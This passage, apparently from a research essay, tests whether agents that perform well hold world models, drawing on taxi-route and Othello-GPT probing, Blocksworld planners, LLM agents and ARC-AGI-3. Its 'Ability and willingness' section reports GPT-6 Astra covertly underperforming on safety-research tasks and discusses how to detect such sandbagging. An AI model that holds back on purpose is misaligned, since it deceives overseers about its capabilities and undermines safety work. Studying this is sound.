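Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treat routes consistently. In a small example grid, intersections A, B, C and D form the top row, E, F, G and H lie below them, and two-way streets connect neighbours. The destination is H.

A taxi can get from A to G by driving "east, east, south" or "south, east, east". The same continuations are legal after either route, such as "east, end" or "north, east, south, end". The *merge test*, which the paper calls sequence compression, samples 30 continuations from the model after one route. The pair of routes passes only if the model gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route.

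The *separation test* compares routes to different places. At both B and C, the legal turns are east, west and south, so the next turn alone can't distinguish them. But "east, east", "east, south, east" and "south, east, east" are all legal from B and run off the grid from C. Recall is the share of such continuations that the model accepts after a route to B and rejects after a route to C. If it rejects only "east, east" after the route to C, its recall is one third. If it also wrongly rejects "west, south" there, only one of the two continuations it accepts for B and rejects for C is actually illegal from C, so its precision is one half.

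| Measure | Shortest paths | Varied shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe reads current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Merge test | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Separation test, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Separation test, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 66% | 64% | 100% |
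| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The separation test unfairly penalizes models that predict shortest paths well. It assumes that a model with the right map will accept every legal turn, but a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give most legal detours almost no probability, so its recall would be low even if its map were flawless.

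This objection doesn't apply to the random-walk model, which failed the merge test about half the time. But even that score could reflect rare errors. If the 30 continuations contain about 1,000 turns in total and errors are independent, one bad turn in 1,400 is enough to produce a score of 0.50. The model scored 100% on continuations of a single turn.

### Forced detours

In the detour test, the researchers overrode some of the model's turns, always leaving a legal route to the destination within 100 turns. For the results in the table, they substituted the legal turn with the lowest probability under the model.

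The shortest-path model seems to have been unable to recover from even one detour. When 1% of turns were replaced, about two thirds of its routes remained valid. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, and at that length almost exactly the same share of routes would contain no replacement. The random-walk model did far better, probably because its training routes wandered across the whole map. When three quarters of its turns were replaced with random turns, rather than with the least likely ones, 74% of its routes were valid.

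More training helps too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, made six passes through the random-walk data instead of one. Their standard transformer scored 0.65 on the merge test and completed 85% of trips with random detours. They trained another model to also predict its next internal state from its current state and the next turn. That model scored 0.71 and completed 95% of trips.

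However, the two measures don't always improve together. A model trained to predict several turns at once also completed 95% of trips, with a merge score of 0.64. Another variant completed 87% with a merge score of only 0.32.

### A bad map or a lost taxi?

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They collected 6,400 trips and, wherever a turn was illegal, added a street that made as much of the remaining route legal as possible. The map had impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, which produced a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

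The control doesn't rule out a model that represents the map accurately but sometimes tracks the taxi's position incorrectly. In the control, the turns after a random error still fit the taxi's true position. If a model confuses one intersection with another, its later turns fit the wrong intersection, and the drawing procedure may have to add a long street that doesn't exist to connect the two.

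Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found evidence for this explanation inside the same model. They identified an activation pattern for each of 4,516 intersections. In one test, they inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the model a legal turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. This is evidence about the transition function because the test covers where a turn leads as well as where the taxi is.

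On their account, the patterns for different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one fades late in long trips if the destination is still far away. Training trips typically began 9 turns from the destination, compared with 32 in the test used to produce the map. Removing the interference from other patterns cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90% in the four main types of failure.

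Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the merge test. In every pair, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both routes, although 94 pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the merge score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test therefore partly measures how hard the rest of the trip is.

The two teams' findings are compatible because Vafa and colleagues studied the map implied by the model's choices, while Beckmann and colleagues studied the map in its activations. The implied map has false streets wherever the model fails to track its location. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, report a similar gap in language models fine-tuned to plan, whose activations can separate valid from invalid actions even when their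 output probabilities do not.

### Reading the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input lists only the squares played, not the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

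They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. Linear probes got more than 20% wrong. The nonlinear probe may therefore have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses.

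Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this objection by changing the probe's labels. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99.6% accuracy. The network apparently represented the board by player rather than by colour.

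Some of this accuracy doesn't depend on tracking which discs change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with a baseline that includes who played on each square and when, but ignores flips. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network has computed the flips. By this standard too, the evidence for a world model is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

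Interventions show that the model uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer, which gave an average of 0.10 errors.

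*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven different language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features.

The results depended heavily on the training games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, and Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on both this model and the one trained on random games. The random-game model scored 0.98 on the merge test, compared with 0 for the championship model. With 10% of moves replaced at random, 97% of the random-game model's games remained legal, compared with only 5% of the championship model's. But the random-game dataset was more than 100 times larger, so style of play may not be the only cause of the difference.

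### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to work out the state of the board by combining many local rules in parallel. It can't update the board one move per layer, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. For example, when a player takes square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. The result is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it.

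*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The neurons that detect whether a move would trap discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. The network also seems to take shortcuts, because Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game it often identifies the legal moves before the layer where it identifies the complete board.

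None of this conflicts with the theorems, and an engineer's parallel circuit might also look like a collection of local checks. The local checks matter more for the conjecture about agent-like structure, because this network, like the Sokoban one, probably has no single module containing the rules of the game.

### States and changes of state

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues' central example of a world model is a simple mapping from activations to the state of the board. A world model in the theorems' sense also has to predict how actions change the state.

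A probe for the current board state provides some evidence about whether Othello-GPT models how moves change the board, because the network never sees the board and must compute the effects of the moves already played. The same probe would show less in a Sokoban agent, which receives the board as input. Even in Othello, the probe doesn't show that the network can predict the effects of future moves.

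Tracking a state can also require little knowledge. On the small grid, a network could locate the taxi by counting its moves in each direction, without any information about which streets exist. A probe could read the taxi's position from the shortest-path model 91% of the time, but the model failed after almost any detour.

Other experiments come closer to testing knowledge of changes. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to read which discs the latest move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score of 97%. Removing this information for one disc changed the model's predictions roughly as expected, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the intervention. But this too concerns a move that has already happened.

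*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used linear probes to separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal move. It also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift between moves. This detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% with a better representation of the activations (chance is 50%). But legality depends only on the current board and whose turn it is, so a network could recognise illegal moves without predicting how legal moves change the board.

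A more direct test would be to give the network an unfinished game, have it predict the board after each possible next move, and check the predictions before any of those moves appeared in the input.

### What carries over to new tasks

A network might represent the board and use it to predict moves, yet rely on something else when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an *inductive-bias probe*. On the small grid, researchers would give each intersection a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few labelled routes, and then ask it for labels after new routes. If the model bases its answers on position, it will give any two routes to G the same label. Over many random labellings, its answers for G and F should also vary independently.

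In the Othello test, each board got a random label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board.

The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also has similar activation patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. They argue that this limits the damage when the model confuses two intersections, since the next turn will probably still be legal.

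These results are compatible with the Othello interventions because the inductive-bias probe measures what a network learns most easily next, which can differ from what it already represents.

The 2025 study also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, but after it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

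Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the input format. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stabilize the predictions. Their transformer fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it received a long history of positions, but developed a representation of forces, as in Newton's theory, when it received only the most recent ones. Accurate prediction alone therefore didn't determine which model of the planets the network learned.

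### Legal moves and regret on goals

A high rate of legal moves may not require a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this in the 2024 study with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

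A model can also make legal moves without playing well. Othello-GPT learned from random games, so its training didn't favor good moves over bad ones. Its regret for the goal of winning could be close to 1 against a strong opponent, even though 99.99% of its moves are legal.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. They call this representation a goal compass. When they removed it, the model's turns remained legal, but the model became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

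Even the taxi models' success at reaching destinations doesn't satisfy the premise of Richens and colleagues, because each destination is a goal of depth one and the models can't take either-or goals.

### The theorems in reverse

The theorem also means that if the transition probabilities in the world model implied by an agent's choices are further from the truth than the bound allows for a given δ, the agent's regret must exceed δ on some goal. Turns in the taxi data have deterministic outcomes, so the bound is zero for any regret below 1. A single false street in the implied map would therefore mean that the agent fails completely on some diagnostic goal.

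A similar argument works for ordinary destinations. Suppose a model on the small grid answers "east, end" when asked for a route from F to H. Its answer implies that the street east of F leads to H, but that street leads to G, so the trip fails. Detours expose such errors because they put the taxi in situations that undisturbed trips rarely reach.

The taxi results fit this prediction. Detours also hurt the two models that did worst on the merge and separation tests the most. But this is weak confirmation, because when every street has a fixed end point, a false street in the implied map is almost the same as a failed trip. We also can't tell from these results whether the model has a bad map or only loses track of its position, since both produce false streets.

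The theorems would be hard to reconcile with a model that completed every trip after any detour but whose choices implied a false map. The random-walk model may not be such a case, even though all its tested routes remained valid when 10% of turns were replaced and it failed half of the merge tests. The detour test follows the model's top choice, while the merge test includes any turn to which the model gives a probability above 1%. Many of the merge failures may therefore involve turns that a taxi following the model would never take.

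Closing streets at random would allow a stricter test. A model's choices between a short route that might be closed and a long one that was always open would imply a probability of closure. The hardest result to explain would be if a model had low regret on a full set of such either-or goals but its probabilities were badly wrong.

The looser conjecture would be doubtful if a model reached every destination despite any detour and a search as thorough as Beckmann and colleagues' found no map inside it.

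## Language-model planners and agents

The taxi models accept only a starting point and a destination, but a language model accepts any goal someone can put into words, including an either-or goal. Measuring its regret is harder, because researchers can calculate the best achievable chance of success for small planning problems but not for most of the tasks people give to language models.

### Stacking blocks

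Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to write plans. In Blocksworld, one of their two environments, an arm moves one block at a time to build a required arrangement of stacks. An action is valid only if its preconditions hold. To lift a block, for example, the arm must be empty and the block must have nothing on it. The model receives the starting arrangement and the goal, and must write the whole plan without help from a solver.

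The researchers trained one version of the model on near-optimal plans from a standard planning program. They trained another on random walks, which take valid actions at random and treat the final arrangement as the goal, and a third on random walks that never return to an earlier arrangement. These are the shares of goals that each version reached on new problems:

| Training plans | 3–5 blocks, as in training | 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
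|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 100% | 59% | 14% | 6% |
| Random walks | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Non-repeating random walks | 99% | 53% | 6% | 0% |

Every Blocksworld problem is solvable and every action is deterministic, so average regret equals the failure rate. For the version trained on near-optimal plans, the failure rate rose from about 0 on problem sizes seen in training to 0.41 with six blocks and 0.94 with ten.

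With ten blocks, none of the plans from the random-walk version reached the goal, but 58% contained only valid actions. This failure therefore doesn't show that the model had the rules for moving a block wrong, even though those rules are the same for any number of blocks. The model may have learned to write plans that were too short, because its training walks were at most five steps long.

### Why activations and outputs can disagree

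Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes to tell valid actions from invalid ones. From the middle layers onwards, the probes had F1 scores close to 1 for every version of the model. They also worked well on problems with six to ten blocks, where the plans mostly failed.

Other probes targeted individual facts about the arrangement after the action. They detected whether the arm was empty but identified poorly which block was on which. This is odd because "unstack A from B" is valid only if A is on B, so a network whose activations separate valid from invalid actions must encode that fact in some form, at least for the two blocks the action names. The low scores may therefore reflect limitations of the probes more than of the network. Emami and colleagues suggest that an imbalance between true and false examples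 could be responsible.

The results were very different when the test used output probabilities. The model passed if it gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one, averaged over the words or word fragments that make up the action. In Blocksworld, the version trained on random walks passed in 80% of cases, the one trained on non-repeating walks in 36%, and the one trained on near-optimal plans in 9%. Some of that 9% may be states with a single valid action, which the model was about to take anyway.

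The different training plans explain much of the gap. In a near-optimal plan, a valid but useless action is about as unlikely as an invalid one, so a model that predicts such plans well gives both almost no probability. A random walk takes every valid action equally often, so a model that predicts random walks well gives valid actions more probability than invalid ones. The ranking test therefore penalises good planners, as the separation test did with the taxi models.

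The two measurements also differ in timing, because the output probability is computed before the network processes the action, while the probe uses activations computed during that processing. The activations can therefore encode that an action is invalid once it appears in the text, even if the network did not assign it a low probability beforehand. Emami and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their results don't show whether the network uses information about validity when it plans.

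### When an agent loses track of the state

Some agents write down their estimate of the current state, so researchers can check that estimate without a probe. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built an agent in which one call to a language model chooses an action based on a written record of the state, and another updates the record after the action, using its result. The agent's three simulated tasks were moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running software tools that depend on each other's outputs.

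In the object-moving task, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had to track five things and always failed with 20 or more. A finer scan showed that success dropped at about 14. Song and Cai then examined failed runs near that point. In 71% to 78% of them, the record became mostly wrong before the agent's first invalid action, typically by two steps. The invalid action came first in at most 3%.

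One would expect this order from an agent that chooses actions by reading the record. The record also describes only the current state, so a mistake in it could come from forgetting an object as easily as from misunderstanding what an action does.

Song and Cai argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a gradual decline, so the sudden drop suggests a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. But small changes in per-step reliability have large effects over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 40-step task in 67% of runs, while one that is right 90% of the time completes it in only 1.5%. If each task tested is twice the size of the last, a steady loss of per-step reliability could look like a sudden drop.

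The results also do not clearly support the paper's statement that stronger models reach the drop later. The drop came at 18.9 for GPT-4o mini but at 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o. All four models tested are well behind the current frontier. The paper reports success rates under a 40-step limit that stayed the same as the tasks grew. Converting these rates to regret would therefore require checking that the largest tasks can be solved in 40 steps.

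Song and Cai's *World Model Science* (2027) finds that agents often keep taking valid actions after losing track of the task. The paper compares the share of valid actions with the accuracy of the agent's state, which the researchers reconstruct from its log. When agents drew intermediate conclusions in GAIA, a set of questions that require gathering evidence, the share of valid actions exceeded the state's accuracy by 0.857. Since that share can't exceed 1, the reconstructed state was at most about 14% accurate. Valid actions are therefore weak evidence of competence here, just as legal moves were in Othello.

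If agents fail because they lose track of the state, teaching them to track it should help. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to describe the current state and predict the next one before training them with rewards. In Sokoban, this raised the success rate of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 25.6% to 59.8%. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the input produced most of that gain, raising success to 52.7% on its own. In FrozenLake, a grid with holes, the coordinates raised success only from 22.1% to 27.6%, while the full method reached 70.9%.

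These experiments show that learning to predict the next state can make an agent more competent. They don't test the theorems' converse claim, that a competent agent has a model.

### A premise that allows some failures

None of the language models discussed so far satisfies a worst-case premise. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that allows occasional failures. The theorem concerns only an agent's *affordances*, the actions that work as intended in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. Its conclusion is therefore limited to a *partial world model*, which covers only the outcomes of those actions.

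The premise is that the agent's regret on a random goal of depth n or less exceeds a limit ζ with probability at most q. (Regret here is the plain difference between the best achievable chance of success and the agent's.) For a deterministic policy, the chance that a recovered transition probability is wrong by φ + ε or more is then at most

ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

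At depth 101 with ζ = 0.1, φ is about 0.055. With ε set to 0.05, the bound applies to the probability of an error of about 0.105 or more. That probability is at most 0.04% if the agent exceeds the regret limit on 1% of goals, and at most 19% if it does so on 10%. At 20% of goals, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that failing on one goal does not make failure on another more likely, which is hard to accept. The robot that was wrong about its door picked the wrong branch for 20 consecutive values of k. If failures were independent and each had a probability of 1%, 20 in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. KataGo's failures were also concentrated in one kind of position. An agent with a false belief fails wherever that belief matters, so the assumption rules out the mistakes that make low average regret weak evidence of an accurate model.

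Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and searched for a sequence of moves that would earn a reward. With three blocks, a search restricted to workable actions found such a sequence after 2.75 simulations on average, while a search over all actions found none in four. This supports using partial models in planning, but the experiments did not involve recovering a model from an agent's choices.

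### Good outcomes from mediocre choices

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, come closest to measuring a language-model agent's regret. In a deterministic version of FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of every action, assuming optimal play for the remaining turns. To compare a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, they sampled 16 actions from each version in each of many states and averaged the values for each state.

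With enough turns, the trained version completed more maps than the original, although it chose better actions in only 42.8% of states. Its advantage was in recovering from bad moves. After the researchers forced a bad move, it chose better actions than the original in 65.7% of states and reached the goal 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the original. With few turns, its overall advantage shrank, and in some tasks the original did better, even though many of the tasks were still solvable.

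This matters for the theorems because the diagnostic goals depend on a first action that the agent can't take back. An agent that does well on ordinary tasks by correcting its mistakes could still have high regret on either-or goals. The result comes from a small model, but the concern applies to any agent whose tasks leave time for second attempts.

The way researchers count successes can also hide regret. When comparing different numbers of turns, Zhu and colleagues counted a map as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would score 90% by that measure, although its regret on a solvable map is 0.75.

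### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Researchers have tested the reliability of frontier models most directly with very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

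The single-try score gives average regret. Because a right answer is always possible, the average regret of these models is one minus that score, or 0.02 to 0.04. Repeated tries show how the failures are distributed. Suppose two models are both right 97% of the time, but one always fails on the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question. The first has a worst-case regret of 1, and the second has 0.03. If a model had to answer each question correctly four times in a row, the first would still score 97%, but the second would score about 89%.

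A large fall under repetition is a better sign for a worst-case premise than no fall, because it suggests that failures are scattered. In every group, each of the five models also got at least one of four attempts right, but a group could still contain one variant that a model never answers correctly. Average regret on easy questions in general is probably lower than these figures, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong.

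Even scattered failures would add up over an agent's many steps, but the exam involves no actions. Kelly and colleagues used single questions so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. The exam measures a success rate and doesn't test whether a model can predict the effects of actions.

### Games without instructions

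ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can work out what its actions do and what counts as winning in a game with no stated rules or goal. At each step, the agent sees a 64×64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions.

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very quickly. The best frontier model scored 0.51% at the benchmark's launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

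The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time, so it is neither a success rate nor an estimate of regret. A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level slowly or from failing some levels altogether. But an agent can score 100% only by completing every level at least as efficiently as the human players. Its regret for "eventually complete the level" is then close to zero on those levels, although better players might need fewer actions.

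This is strong evidence of competence in unfamiliar environments, and it would be surprising if an agent could achieve it without learning how each game works. But it does not test the premise, because completing a level is a goal of depth one and the benchmark never requires the agent to weigh one possible outcome against its opposite.

### Where the agent ends

GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The standard run used the maximum reasoning effort, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, so a lack of thinking time doesn't explain the lower score.

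Zeng and colleagues found an even larger difference. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% alone and 95.35% in their harness, which left the model's weights unchanged. In the harness, the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Some of the gain may come from reruns, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

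A competence premise applies to a policy, and the same model in two harnesses has two policies. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol satisfies a premise therefore depends on its notes, tools and instructions. The structural prediction also applies to the whole system. In the harness of Zeng and colleagues, the model of the game is a readable program, and it might be hard to find in the network's activations. A researcher who probed only the network could wrongly conclude that a highly competent agent had no world model.

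Notes and programs also make interventions easier. A researcher can change one line of a file without access to the weights, and can predict exactly how the agent's choices should change if it relies on that line.

Such a check is necessary because an agent may have access to a world model without using it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting in the real one. Some agents used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. In the interactive tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy available. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the system as a whole (agent plus copy) often failed in these tasks despite having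 a perfect transition function.

### Prompts, sampling and open-ended tasks

The theorems' assumptions about the environment are hard to satisfy outside games. A 1,024-byte file has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, so nobody could list the states of a coding agent's computer, and most transitions occur only once. The agent also sees only the output of its commands. A tester can restore a saved copy of the computer to offer many goals from the same state, but can't recall an email the agent has sent. Cifuentes's extension to partial observation doesn't help much, because these agents have a limited number of turns.

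When an agent receives its goals as prompts, the same goal can be worded in many ways, and the agent might choose correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. Treating each wording as a separate goal makes the test stricter, but the test then partly measures reading comprehension. The diagnostic goals also require arithmetic. An agent could know that a door opens half the time and still misjudge the chance of more than 30 successes in 50 attempts. Giving the agent a calculator removes that difficulty, but the calculator then becomes part of the tested system.

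Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same prompt can produce different actions. The regret therefore depends on whether the agent is defined as a model that answers once or as one that answers several times and follows the majority. Suppose one branch of a goal succeeds with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and a single answer picks the better branch nine times in ten. An agent that answers once succeeds with probability 0.86, so its regret is about 0.09. An agent that follows the majority of five answers picks the better branch more than 99% of the time, and its regret is below 0.01.

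### Ability and willingness

All these measurements assume that the agent is trying to succeed. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as work on AI capabilities, without disclosing that it was holding back. A tester who used only the safety tasks would have underestimated the model's ability.

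Deliberate underperformance can only raise measured regret. Low regret is therefore still good evidence of competence, provided that the agent hasn't cheated or seen the answers, but high regret could mean that the agent either can't or won't do better. The theorems are about what an agent does, so they guarantee nothing about an agent that holds back, even if it has an excellent world model.

Recovery depends on how an agent underperforms. An agent that deliberately chose the worse branch of every either-or goal would reveal as much as one that always chose the better branch, because its choice would switch at the same value of k. An agent that chose at random would reveal nothing. Matched tasks with different framings, like the ones OpenAI used, can help a tester detect deliberate underperformance, but an agent that held back equally under both framings would look merely incompetent.

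### A test with an unreliable arm

Blocksworld with four blocks is small enough to test both the premise and the prediction. It has 125 states: 73 arrangements with an empty arm and 52 in which the arm holds a block. To make the outcomes uncertain, the tester could give each block a different probability of being lifted successfully, such as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. A failed lift changes nothing. The agent knows the ordinary rules but not these probabilities. It sees the whole arrangement and can reach any state from any other by retrying failed lifts.

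The agent would first practise by lifting each block about 50 times. Every later test would start from a copy of the agent saved after practice, so that it couldn't use what it learned in one test in another.

The tester would then measure ordinary competence with tasks such as "starting with all four blocks on the table, build a tower of three within six steps". Only two blocks need lifting. Lifting the two most reliable ones succeeds 96% of the time, and lifting the two least reliable ones succeeds 36% of the time. Choosing the least reliable pair loses 63% of the best achievable chance of success (1 − 0.359/0.964), a regret of 0.63. A planning program can calculate the best achievable chance for any task of this kind.

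The environment needs two extra actions for the diagnostic goals, a red button and a blue button that do nothing. A typical goal would be "press red and then have block A come up at most k times in the next 20 attempts, or press blue and then have it come up more than k times". With k from 0 to 19 and four blocks, there are 80 such goals. Swapping the buttons and using three wordings gives 480 prompts. Taking the majority of five answers to each prompt requires 2,400 short replies. The agent would have a calculator. Running 2,000 randomly chosen goals to the end would show whether the agent carries out the branch it picks, and would estimate average regret to within about 0.04.

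If block A comes up with probability 0.7, an agent that knows this will switch from blue to red at k = 14, which gives the correct estimate of 14/20. If the agent's regret is at most 0.1 on all the goals for this block, the theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than 0.11. It is fairest, though, to compare the estimate with the frequency the agent saw in practice, because after 50 lifts that frequency would typically differ from the true probability by about 0.06, however good the agent is.

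The tester should run every test under several conditions. In one, the agent keeps the full record of its practice. In another, it keeps only its own notes, and in a third, it keeps its notes and can also write programs. The tester could also describe the task to some copies of the agent as warehouse work and to others as a test of AI planning, which would help show whether willingness to do the task affects the results.

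The most informative step would be to edit the notes so that they indicate block A comes up nine times in ten. If the agent relies on its notes, its switch should move from k = 14 to k = 18, and it should start to prefer block A when it builds towers. If only the switch moved, the agent would be using the notes to answer questions about odds and something else to build towers. Its low regret on the diagnostic goals would then be weak evidence about how it builds them.
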